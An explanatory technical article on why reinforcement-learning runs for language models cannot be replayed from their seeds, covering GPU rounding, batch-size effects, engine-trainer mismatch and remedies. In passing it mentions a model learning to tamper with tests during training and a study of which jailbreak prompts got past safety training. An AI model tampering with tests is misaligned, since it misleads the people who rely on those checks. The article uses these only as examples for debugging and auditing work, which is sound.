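# Why large reinforcement-learning training runs cannot be replayed from their seeds: nondeterminism, asynchrony and the remedies

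## What does replaying a reinforcement-learning run mean, and what does a seed fix?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own output. The model answers a question several times, and a program or a second model scores the answers. Training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Repeating this thousands of times can change a model a great deal. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that RL raised the average accuracy of one of its models on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

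Replaying a run means going through it again, from its starting point or from its records, to get the same result or to find out how that result came about. Programs that need randomness take it from a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting integer, the seed, into a long fixed sequence of numbers. A program run twice with the same seed, code and data should do the same thing both times, but large RL runs usually do not, because of how a single training step works.

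### One training step

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. RL researchers call the model, with its weights at a given moment, the policy. They call one complete response a rollout, which includes the results of any tools the model uses along the way, such as a search engine. The probability of a long response is the product of thousands of factors below one, so the software stores the logarithms of those factors, called log-probabilities, and adds them.

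Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, shows the whole loop. A step begins with a batch of questions. An inference engine, separate software such as vLLM or SGLang that generates text quickly, samples a group of responses to each question. A reward function scores them. In mathematics it can compare the final answer with the known one, and in coding it can run tests. Each response then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the others in its group:

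advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The trainer, a different program such as Megatron or FSDP, calculates how to change each weight so that the tokens of above-average responses become more likely and those of below-average responses less likely. It then changes the weights slightly in that direction. The new weights go to the inference engine, and the next step begins.

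Suppose that 4 of 16 responses are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If one of the wrong responses is right in a second run, the advantages become 1.48 and −0.67. That one response changes how much the other 15 contribute to the update, and the updated weights generate every later response.

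In the simplest case, the responses come from the same policy that the trainer is updating. Such data is on-policy, and all other data is off-policy. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of sampling. To save time, *DeepSeek-R1* generated 8,192 responses at once and split them at random into 16 mini-batches of 512, one for each update. By the last mini-batch, the trainer was learning from responses generated by a policy 15 updates older than the current one. This gap, measured in updates, is the data's staleness. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) uses the term "behaviour policy" for the older policy, which stays frozen while the trainer works through its responses.

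Trainers correct for the gap with the importance ratio: the probability that the trainer's current weights give to a token, divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy drew a token with probability 0.20 and the current policy gives it 0.30, the ratio is 1.5 and the token counts one and a half times as much in the update. GRPO also limits this ratio, using a method from the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio and by the ratio clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, then uses the smaller product as the token's objective. With ε at 0.2 and a positive advantage, a token whose ratio has passed 1.2 no longer contributes to the gradient. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) describes clipping as a way to discourage updates that would carry the policy far from the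 old one and to keep a few very large ratios from making the gradient estimate noisy. The cutoff makes replay harder because a difference in the last digits of a probability can move a token across it.

GRPO also restrains the policy by subtracting from the objective a small multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference policy, which is an earlier copy of the model. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average difference between a token's log-probabilities under the two distributions, over tokens drawn from the first, and it is zero when the distributions agree. *DeepSeek-R1* used a multiple of 0.001 and replaced the reference with a newer copy every 400 steps, so replaying a step also requires the reference copy used at that step.

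Some data is off-policy unintentionally, because the inference engine and the trainer give the same token different probabilities even with the same weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits the importance ratio into an update ratio, for the change in weights, and a mismatch ratio, for the disagreement between the two programs. Suppose the engine drew a token with probability 0.48, the trainer computes 0.50 for it under the same weights, and after some updates the trainer computes 0.55. The update ratio is 0.55/0.50, or 1.10, the mismatch ratio is 0.50/0.48, or 1.04, and their product is 1.15. The engine has to record the 0.48 when it draws the token, because the trainer would compute 0.50.

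### What a seed controls

A seed controls random draws. In pretraining, the earlier phase in which a model learns to predict text, these draws determine the initial weights and the order of the data. An RL run normally loads its initial weights from an existing model, so the remaining random draws determine the order of the questions and the model's sampled answers. Randomness in sampling matters more here than elsewhere because the model trains on those answers.

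Even fixing the random draws takes some care. The documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) for the deep-learning library PyTorch describes separate seeds for PyTorch, Python and the numerical library NumPy, and further seeds for the worker processes that load data. Sampling is harder to fix if many requests share one generator, because the engine hands out random numbers in the order it serves the requests, and that order varies with the load. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the random numbers a run draws as a separate ingredient of the finished model, because they depend on the scheduling of distributed workers as well as on the seeds.

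One solution, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, is a sampler that accepts a seed with each request. It hashes the seed to generate noise, then adds the noise to the model's scores for the candidate tokens before choosing one. The same scores and seed always yield the same token, however busy the engine is, but the seed can't guarantee that the scores will be the same.

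A seed does not set the order in which a GPU adds up numbers, and that order affects the last digits of the sum. It also does not set timing, such as which of two rollouts finishes first and so reaches the trainer first. Even with identical seeds, PyTorch does not guarantee the same results across its releases, individual code changes or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU. Timing can also change the arithmetic. NVIDIA's cuDNN library can time several algorithms for an operation called a convolution and keep the fastest. According to PyTorch, noise in these measurements may lead to a different choice on the next run, even on the same machine.

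A seed cannot fix the output of outside services. The experiments in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) passed the run's seed to a hosted language model with each query, but the answers still varied when the seed was fixed. An RL run that uses such a service to judge responses, or as a tool, is subject to the same variation.

Some direct evidence shows how little a seed can guarantee, although it comes from pretraining. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, pretrained a one-billion-parameter model twice more from its original seed, gave all the copies the same safety training, and compared which hostile prompts got past that training. Results for the same-seed copies correlated at 0.844, barely above the 0.814 for models from different seeds.

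### Three aims of replay

Re-execution starts again from the seed, the code and the initial state and regenerates everything, including the rollouts. It has the strictest software requirements. LMSYS reports two GRPO runs on the model Qwen3-8B with identical curves. To achieve this, the engineers used per-request seeds, changed to a version of the attention kernel (a kernel is a GPU program for one operation) that allows a deterministic backward pass, switched the trainer and PyTorch into deterministic modes, and set three environment variables, one of which fixes the pattern in which GPUs combine their results.

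Re-execution allows a controlled experiment on a single run. An engineer can remove one set of questions or one reward rule and attribute every later difference to that change. Re-execution is also the strongest check on whether a developer trained a model as it claims, because an outsider can repeat the procedure and see whether it produces the published weights.

Record-based replay feeds the trainer the rollouts and events that the original run logged. It is useful for investigating what happened inside the run. If the loss (the quantity that training minimises) jumps at step 5,000, an engineer can restore the state just before it, process the same batch again with more measurements, and look for a faulty reward or an extreme importance ratio. If the jump doesn't recur on the same inputs, the hardware or nondeterministic arithmetic becomes a more likely cause. The same method can trace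 an unwanted behaviour, such as tampering with tests, to the rollouts that reinforced it, by recomputing what each contributed to the update. Fresh rollouts would be of little use for this unless they matched the originals exactly, because the model did not learn the behaviour from them.

Records are a weaker check on a developer's claims in RL than in other training. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) replays training from sealed records to audit supervised fine-tuning, where the client supplies the training data and knows what it should be. In RL the run itself generates the data, so a replay could confirm that every update follows correctly from the logged rollouts without establishing that the policy produced them.

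Statistical reproduction means training again, preferably with several seeds, and checking for similar curves and final behaviour rather than bit-for-bit identical results. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) explicitly adopts this aim, partly because one of its simulators cannot restore its starting conditions from a seed. A reproduction should match the averages over seeds and their intervals, but need not match any individual training trajectory. This is the right standard for judging whether a method works. Statistical reproduction can also show how often a given set-up produces an unwanted behaviour, which a replay of one run cannot. But it will not explain a particular loss spike, and it is a loose audit, since a developer who departed somewhat from the stated procedure could still get results within the normal spread.

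The averages need several runs, and runs are expensive. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), on RL for language-model agents, computes each of its original main results from one run with seed 0 and does not claim that its distributed kernels or asynchronous environments are bitwise deterministic. It reports two seeds for some of the settings in additional experiments. For settings with only one seed, a reader cannot count on repeating the trajectory or tell how typical it was.

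### The state behind one step

Replay often starts in the middle of a run, from a saved state or checkpoint, and the weights alone are not enough for that. Xia and colleagues count the following as the complete state of a training step in their setting:

- the weights that training changes;
- the optimizer's moments, two running averages for each weight (of its gradient and of the gradient's square) that scale the next move;
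- the state of the random-number generator, meaning how far along its sequence it has got;
- the position of the scheduler, which varies the learning rate over the run, along with the step counters;
- the data cursor, which marks the examples already used.

A run that resumes without one of these can take a different course even though its weights look plausible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the size of a checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model at about 840 GB, or twelve bytes per parameter: four for the weight and four for each of the optimizer's two moments.

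RL adds to the list. If *DeepSeek-R1*'s trainer had stopped after the seventh of its sixteen updates, an exact continuation would have needed the nine remaining mini-batches, with their rewards and stored log-probabilities. Systems that generate and train at the same time also have queues of finished rollouts and others still in progress. The inference engine holds its own copy of the weights, perhaps an older one, and a cache of intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. When the model acts as an agent, the running processes and files in its environment are also part of the state. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering such runs after failures, has to balance the slowdown from checkpointing the environment often against the extra work to regenerate after a crash if checkpoints are infrequent.

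Crash recovery saves much of this state, but only to keep a run going, which is a weaker requirement than replay. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that unless the trainer saves its weights at every step, it can restart after a failure with weights that no longer match those of the surviving inference engines. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one system whose rollout workers can keep generating while the trainer restarts, and another that can resume on a different number of GPUs. Both systems preserve progress, but they may not return the run to the path it would have taken without the interruption, because the workers in the first produce rollouts on a different timetable and the change in GPU count in the second divides the arithmetic differently. A log meant for replay therefore has to include failures and restarts as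 well as the data.

Four causes account for most of the difficulty, and they enter the loop at different points.

| Cause | Where it enters the loop | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| GPU arithmetic that depends on how work is batched | Sampling in the inference engine; gradient computation in the trainer | The last digits of probabilities and gradients, and through them the tokens |
| Inference engine and trainer disagree about the same weights | Between sampling and update, in the importance ratio | Whether data meant to be on-policy really is |
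| Rollouts from outdated policies | The queue between inference engine and trainer | Which rollouts reach a given update, and how stale they are |
| Rollouts that span weight updates | The transfer of new weights during generation | Which policy version produced each token |

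## Why does the same computation on a GPU give different bits?

Computers store most of a language model's numbers in floating-point form, which has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. After each operation, the hardware rounds the result to fit. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230. The same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1230. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Unlike exact addition, floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the result can depend on how the numbers are grouped.

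GPUs do the same thing in binary. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, keeps 7 bits after the leading one, FP16 keeps 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. BF16 has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. FP32 gives the same answer in both orders here, but with other numbers the order can change the FP32 result too.

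Longer sums can be added in more orders. A short program in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The true total is zero, but the program gets 102 different answers, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. A single output of a matrix multiplication in a language model is often a sum of several thousand products.

A GPU spreads this work over many parallel cores. If there are plenty of separate sums, each core can take a whole sum and add it up in a fixed order, but if there are only a few, several cores have to share each one. For a sum of 100 numbers, five cores might add 20 each, and a final step then combines the five subtotals. The result can depend on how many pieces the software cuts the sum into, since four pieces of 25 may round differently from five of 20. It can also depend on the order in which the subtotals arrive,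 unless the software combines them in a fixed sequence.

### Atomic additions

An atomic addition is a hardware instruction that lets many cores add to the same memory location without overwriting one another. The hardware adds every contribution, but in whatever order the cores finish. A kernel that combines its subtotals this way can return different bits from the same inputs, so it lacks run-to-run determinism.

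Most kernels don't need atomic additions. According to Thinking Machines, the typical forward pass of a language model, which computes token probabilities, contains none, because kernel writers have found ways to combine subtotals in a fixed order with almost no loss of speed. The main exception is in the backward pass, where the trainer computes gradients.

Attention is the clearest case. In an attention layer, each token has a query, which the model compares with the keys of earlier tokens to decide how much of each one's value to take in. *DASH* (2026), a paper on faster deterministic training, describes the backward pass of FlashAttention, the standard family of attention kernels. FlashAttention divides the keys and values among the cores. Each core can fully compute the gradients for its own keys and values, but the gradient for a query is the sum of contributions from every core that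 holds relevant keys. The conventional implementation combines these contributions with atomic additions.

DeepSeek (2026) met similar problems when it wrote the kernels for its DeepSeek-V4 models. In the backward pass of sparse attention, where each query uses only some of the earlier tokens, the conventional method adds up the gradients of keys and values atomically. In mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, several GPUs write to the same buffer on a receiving GPU. They determine their write positions at run time, so the layout depends on timing. A third problem came from a matrix multiplication with only 24 outputs per token, so small that the software has to divide each sum among cores.

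*FoldAttention* (2026) reports that nondeterministic attention kernels produced identical bits on repeated runs for at most 8% of the input shapes tested. A trainer that uses such kernels will therefore usually compute slightly different gradients each time, even with the same rollouts, weights and batch. Deterministic versions exist, but they are slower.

### Batch size

The forward pass normally has no atomic additions, so they cannot explain why an inference engine gives different answers to the same prompt. The popular explanation is still that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and that rounding makes the result depend on that order. Horace He, who wrote the Thinking Machines essay in September 2025, calls this the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis and considers it incomplete. One of the versions he quotes is from Yuan and colleagues.

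His first piece of evidence is a short test that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU in BF16. The results are bitwise identical every time, even though the GPU runs many cores at once and rounds constantly.

The result for a request can change with the size of the batch it is processed in. An inference engine processes many requests together, and each request contributes one or more rows to a large matrix. The rows are mathematically independent, but the software uses different kernels, or divides the sums differently, depending on how many rows there are. Horace He multiplied a single row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, then repeated the calculation with that row as the first of 2,048. The two results for the row differed by as much as 1,669. His inputs exaggerate the effect because they produce huge positive and negative products that nearly cancel. Each calculation gives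 the same answer whenever it is repeated, so the kernel is run-to-run deterministic, but it is not batch-invariant because the answer for a row depends on how many other rows are present.

A server's load determines how many requests it batches together. The batch size determines the order of the sums, and the order determines the last digits. If the server received the same requests and batched them in the same way, it would return exactly the same answers. A user controls only one of those requests, so to the user the answers vary for no visible reason. He adds that servers running on CPUs or on TPUs, Google's AI chips, have the same problem.

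Unlike a public service, an RL run uses its own software to issue all the requests, so it would be repeatable if every request joined and left the batch at the same point each time. But the batch shrinks as short responses finish and grows as new questions arrive, and a delay of a few milliseconds in either can change the size of the batch in which a token is processed.

### One thousand answers to the same question

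To see how much this matters, Horace He asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of token. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. This uses no random numbers, so all the answers should have been the same.

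The 1,000 answers included 80 distinct versions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. At token 103, where the answers gave his birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 could account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so most of the variety must have come from later splits among the 992.

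He then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of each sum the same whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is the test's strongest evidence that the differences came from batch size, because some variation would have remained if cores finishing in an unpredictable order had been responsible. The test covers only one prompt on one model, but others have since obtained compatible results.

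Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, used a much smaller model with half a billion parameters. They ran the same sequences through it one at a time, again one at a time as a control, and then in batches of 32. Batching changed the top-ranked token at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), while the control run changed none. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared greedy runs on the same GPU with different seeds, although the seed should not affect greedy decoding. In ordinary BF16, up to 25% of the answers differed, which they attribute to changes in batch composition.

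### What else changes the order of a sum

Batch size is the most common trigger, but anything that alters how the software divides a sum can have the same effect.

Matrix multiplication kernels normally divide the output into tiles and assign each tile to one core, which computes all of its sums. A 1,024 by 1,024 output cut into 128 by 128 tiles occupies only 64 cores, too few to keep a large GPU busy. The software may then use split-K, which also splits each sum into pieces (K is the usual name for the sum's length). A small batch makes split-K more likely. It can also lead the software to use a different instruction on the tensor cores, the GPU's units for multiplying small matrices, or to avoid those cores altogether. Either change may alter the order of the additions.

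Whether split-K gives the same bits for the same batch depends on the kernel. Thinking Machines discusses it as a deterministic method that breaks batch invariance, whereas Cooper and colleagues describe a classic version that combines the partial sums with atomic additions, so even the same batch may give different bits. An engineer who wants to replay a run has to check which version the kernel uses.

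Attention has a similar method, called split-KV. When a model generates text, each new token has only one query, but that query may attend to thousands of earlier tokens, whose keys and values the engine keeps in a cache. To use more cores, the software splits the cached keys and values into parts. It might split 1,000 cached tokens into four parts of 250, or into a different number of parts if other requests are already keeping the GPU busy.

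The result also depends on how the engine reads a prompt. During prefill, the stage that processes the prompt, the engine can take all the tokens at once or split them into chunks so that a long prompt does not delay other requests. Suppose a kernel handles tokens in blocks of 32, so a prompt of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in the cache and the kernel treats them separately from the other 48, the cached tokens need three blocks and the new ones two, and the kernel combines five subtotals instead of four. Prefix caching has the same effect. It reuses cached keys and values when two prompts begin alike, as all the prompts in a GRPO group do, so the arithmetic can depend on whether another request has already filled the cache.

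Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested these triggers one at a time on vLLM and SGLang in their default modes, using one GPU and BF16. They compared all the scores for the next token and counted a pair as matching only if every bit was equal. To test prefill against decode, they compared reading a response all at once with generating it token by token.

| What varied | vLLM, Llama3.1-8B | SGLang, Llama3.1-8B | vLLM, Gemma3-4B | SGLang, Gemma3-4B |
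|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and order of the batch | 177 of 296 match | 156 of 296 | 70 of 296 | 81 of 296 |
| Chunks in which the engine read the prompt | 49 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 42 of 90 |
| Prefill against decode | 53 of 384 | 59 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Reuse of a cached prefix | 3 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The prefix test is small, but every trigger changed some results with both engines and both models. So holding the batch size constant would not be enough to make an ordinary engine repeat its results.

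With large models, the result can also depend on the tensor-parallel size, which is the number of GPUs that share each layer's weight matrices. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2026) traces the problem to the last matrix multiplication in each attention block and each feed-forward block. In these multiplications the GPUs split each sum among themselves, whereas in the others each GPU computes whole sums for different outputs. Two GPUs therefore produce two subtotals for each output and four produce four, so changing the tensor-parallel size changes the order of addition even if every kernel is deterministic. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, this changed accuracy by more than 4%, which is little more than one answer because the test has only 30 problems.

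A different GPU model can change the arithmetic because libraries select different kernels for different hardware, and because each generation of tensor cores has its own internal rounding, which NVIDIA does not document. Cooper and colleagues ran three language models on four benchmarks with identical software on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. In BF16 with greedy decoding, the answer text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the test.

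Some software also times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, as cuDNN can for convolutions. Cooper and colleagues ran such a search for nine sizes of matrix multiplication, and it chose the same version on all three GPUs for only three of the sizes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the choice for one of the nine sizes, because versions with nearly equal speeds changed order in the ranking.

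Library versions matter for the same reason. A new release can contain new kernels or new rules for selecting them, so a replay needs the original versions as well as the original GPU model. Differences can also come from the input. Cooper and colleagues found that the prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. Tests that ran past midnight used different prompts, which produced up to 37.6% divergence that looked like a hardware effect.

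Tests can miss the effect of batch size. With the model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in BF16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 8 or 16 changed the scores at more than half of the positions when sequences were 384 tokens long, while batches of 32 changed none. At 512 tokens, no batch size they tried changed any scores. The library probably used the same order of addition in those cases. Someone who tested only sequences of 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the engine was batch-invariant. Each combination of shapes leads to one of a small number of fixed calculations, so the differences are not random noise.

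### Precision, batch size and GPU count

Yuan and colleagues made the most detailed early measurements, in a paper later titled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five mathematics and coding benchmarks. They ran each model in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They tested every configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32, using greedy decoding.

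The most striking results were for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On AIME 2024, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. The standard deviation of its answer length on the same problem averaged 9,190 tokens in BF16, 5,990 in FP16 and zero in FP32. The paper's abstract describes the BF16 figures as variation of "up to" 9% and 9,000 tokens, but they are standard deviations, so the largest gaps between configurations were wider. AIME 2024 has few problems, which exaggerates the variation in accuracy. On MATH500, which has 500, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy in BF16 was only 1.04 points.

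The text itself changed more often than that modest figure suggests. More than 90% of the MATH500 answers diverged somewhere in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32, and the BF16 answers often diverged early. Many of the different texts must have reached equally good answers. That helps people who use benchmarks, but not anyone replaying an RL run, because the trainer learns from every token. Models that do not reason at length varied less. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation of answer length in BF16 on AIME averaged 211 tokens.

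Yuan and colleagues also found that the probabilities generally varied more with four GPUs than with two, slightly more on A100s than on L40S GPUs, and, less intuitively, more with small batches than with large ones. They offer explanations but did not test them. The batch-size effect may not be general. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty varied the batch from 2 to 64 sequences on one GPU, the typical size of the disturbance changed by only 3%. Their model was far smaller, so the results do not directly conflict.

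Later studies support the finding on precision. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the same 32,640 positions alone and in batches of 32, and the top-ranked token changed 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 and never in FP32. The smallest disturbance in BF16 was exactly eight times that in FP16, as expected, because BF16 has three fewer bits of precision. Cooper and colleagues confirmed that calculating in FP32 removes nearly all divergence between GPU models, though in five of their 12 tests answers still differed on up to 0.51% of the problems.

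Two runs must also use the same numerical precision. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware, across six models and three benchmarks. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text.

### From a last digit to a different token

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which the software converts into a probability. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so a difference in the last digits changes its choice only if the difference exceeds the gap between the two highest logits.

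Yuan and colleagues show one such case. In one configuration, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the answer continued with "know". In another, the two were nearly equal, at 46.64% and 46.65%, and the answer continued with "have". The logit gap in the first configuration was about 0.125, which is one BF16 step for numbers between 16 and 32. Once two answers differ by a word, the model is continuing from different text, and the rest of the answers can be entirely different.

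Cooper and colleagues measured both the gaps and the disturbances. At a typical position the gap is large, with medians between 4 and 19 depending on the model. But at about 1% of positions it is below 0.1, which means that the top token is at most 11% more probable than the runner-up. Moving from one type of GPU to another in BF16 changed the gap by a median of 0.063. The chance of a different token is then roughly

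chance per token = ½ × (probability that the gap is smaller than the disturbance)

where the half is there because a disturbance may also widen the gap. For small gaps, the probability in brackets is roughly proportional to the size of the disturbance, with a factor of between 0.06 and 0.17. Taking 0.1 as the factor and 0.063 as the disturbance at every position gives a chance of 0.3% per token. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one change is

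1 − (1 − 0.00315)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

In Cooper and colleagues' FP32 tests, the median disturbance between an A100 and an L40S was 0.000018, for which the same calculation predicts a divergence rate of about 0.09%. Their more careful version predicted rates that were typically 1.5 times those they measured, which is close given that the rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%. The number of changes is roughly proportional to the disturbance, so reducing the disturbance tenfold reduces the changes about tenfold, but only bitwise identical scores eliminate them.

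RL rollouts normally use random sampling instead of greedy decoding. Fixing the seed makes the random numbers repeatable, but a small numerical difference can still change which token is chosen when two candidates nearly tie. SGLang's seeded sampler adds noise to the logits and picks the token with the highest total. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the output of inference providers, uses the same method under its usual name, Gumbel-max sampling, which comes from the distribution of the noise. Suppose two tokens have logits of 5.00 and 3.00, a gap wide enough to make greedy decoding safe. If the noise adds 0.10 to the first and 2.08 to the second, the totals are 5.10 and 5.08, and a disturbance of 0.03 in the wrong direction changes the choice. The tokens at risk are those with nearly equal totals after the noise is added, which may include tokens that greedy decoding would never confuse.

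*Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) shows that two programs using the same noise can choose different tokens only if the two highest totals of logit plus noise are within twice the largest difference between the programs' logits for any token. The paper also compares this sampler, Gumbel-max, with another common one, which lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token where a random number falls. With the line method, small changes in the probabilities of many unlikely tokens can add up and move the boundaries of the likely ones. When a sampler and a trainer used the same model and noise, they disagreed on 3.7% of uncertain tokens with the line method and 1.6% with Gumbel-max. These figures include differences between the two programs, so they do not isolate the effect of batch size, but they suggest that the choice of sampler alone can more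 than halve the number of changed tokens.

A single changed token makes a rollout different. Zhang and colleagues sampled answers to AIME problems from Qwen3-8B with fixed seeds in 12 configurations, combining four tensor-parallel sizes with three batch sizes. On average, each problem got 12 different answers, one per configuration. With batch-invariant kernels, the average was still 7.87 because the order of the sums still depended on the number of GPUs.

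## Why do the inference engine and the trainer disagree about the same weights?

Even if an inference engine gave the same answer every time, the trainer would still disagree with it slightly, because the two run different code on the same weights. In the first section's example, the engine gave a token a probability of 0.48 and the trainer gave it 0.50. Researchers call this difference the training-inference mismatch. For a single token, it is

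δ = log(trainer's probability) − log(engine's probability)

In that example, δ is 0.041.

The mismatch would remain even if both programs were deterministic. They would give probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48 every time they processed the same tokens in the same way. This obstructs replay because the trainer cannot recover the engine's probabilities by recomputing them, so anyone who kept the text of the rollouts but not the engine's log-probabilities has lost part of the run. The run also depends on the particular pair of programs, since replacing either with a newer version can change the tokens, the importance ratios and the updates, even if the new version is just as correct.

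### How far apart the two programs are

In an August 2025 post, Yao, Liu and colleagues reported loading the same weights into the inference engine vLLM and the trainer FSDP. They found that vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 while FSDP gave those same tokens a probability of 0.

For most tokens, the two probabilities are much closer than that. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two programs on one sentence from Qwen3-8B's answer to an AIME problem, "The problem states that there exist real numbers". They give nearly the same probabilities to most of the words. At "that", however, the trainer's most likely token was a colon with a line break, at 56%. In training runs with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average size of δ was small, but the largest value in a batch sometimes came close to 1, so one probability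 was about 2.7 times the other.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured the average over about 20 million tokens. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with SGLang, then had the trainer Megatron compute the probabilities of the same tokens. With r as the trainer's probability divided by the engine's, they estimated the KL divergence as the average of

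r − 1 − log r

The token with probabilities 0.50 and 0.48 would contribute 0.00085. The average was 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B and 0.00154 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

These numbers are small, but a response contains thousands of tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of theirs. If every δ were about 0.04 in size with a random sign, the total over 10,000 tokens would typically be about 4 in either direction. The trainer's and the engine's probabilities for the whole response would then differ by a factor of about 55.

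### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the disagreement comes from the rounding described in the previous section. Engines use kernel libraries designed for fast inference, such as FlashInfer, that trainers cannot use, and trainers usually divide the model among GPUs differently. Engines also generate a response one token at a time, whereas trainers process all its tokens in parallel. That difference alone changed most of the scores in Qin and colleagues' tests, even within a single engine.

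Low precision makes these differences larger. Some teams accept a larger mismatch in order to generate rollouts faster with 8-bit numbers. The engine then runs a more coarsely rounded version of the policy, so it would disagree with the trainer even if both added numbers in the same order.

Mixture-of-experts models can turn a tiny numerical difference into a large one. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the expert sub-networks and picks the few with the highest scores. Suppose the engine selects experts 2 and 7, with expert 5 just behind. A difference in the last digits can lead the trainer to select 2 and 5 instead, and the token then passes through different weights. Ma and colleagues found that about 10% of routing decisions differed between SGLang and Megatron, and that 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Tokens whose probabilities in the engine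 and the trainer differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in Qwen3-8B.

Sometimes the two programs compute different quantities, and more precise arithmetic would not fix the mismatch. Before an engine draws a token, it may divide the logits by a temperature or discard unlikely tokens. If it then reports log-probabilities from before those steps, they don't describe the distribution it sampled from. For example, if two candidate tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73, but at a temperature of 0.5 the engine draws it with probability 0.88. If the engine reports 0.73 and the trainer correctly computes 0.88, the importance ratio is 1.2 although the weights have not changed, which is enough to reach the clipping limit when ε is 0.2.

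### Changing only the engine

ServiceNow ran into several of these problems at once when it moved its RL library, PipelineRL, from vLLM 0.8.5 to 0.18.1, which contains a rewritten engine called V1. Its post *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026), published on Hugging Face, compares the same training workload on both versions. With the new engine, the trainer's log-probabilities and the reward diverged from the old engine's curves early in training.

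The engineers restored these metrics with four changes. They first set V1 to report log-probabilities after temperature and filtering, instead of the raw ones it reports by default. This centred the average ratio on 1, but the share of clipped tokens, the KL divergence and the reward were still off. They then switched off two V1 defaults, prefix caching and asynchronous scheduling, and made V1 load new weights during generation the way the old engine did. Last, they had V1 compute the final layer, which produces the logits, in FP32, as the trainer did.

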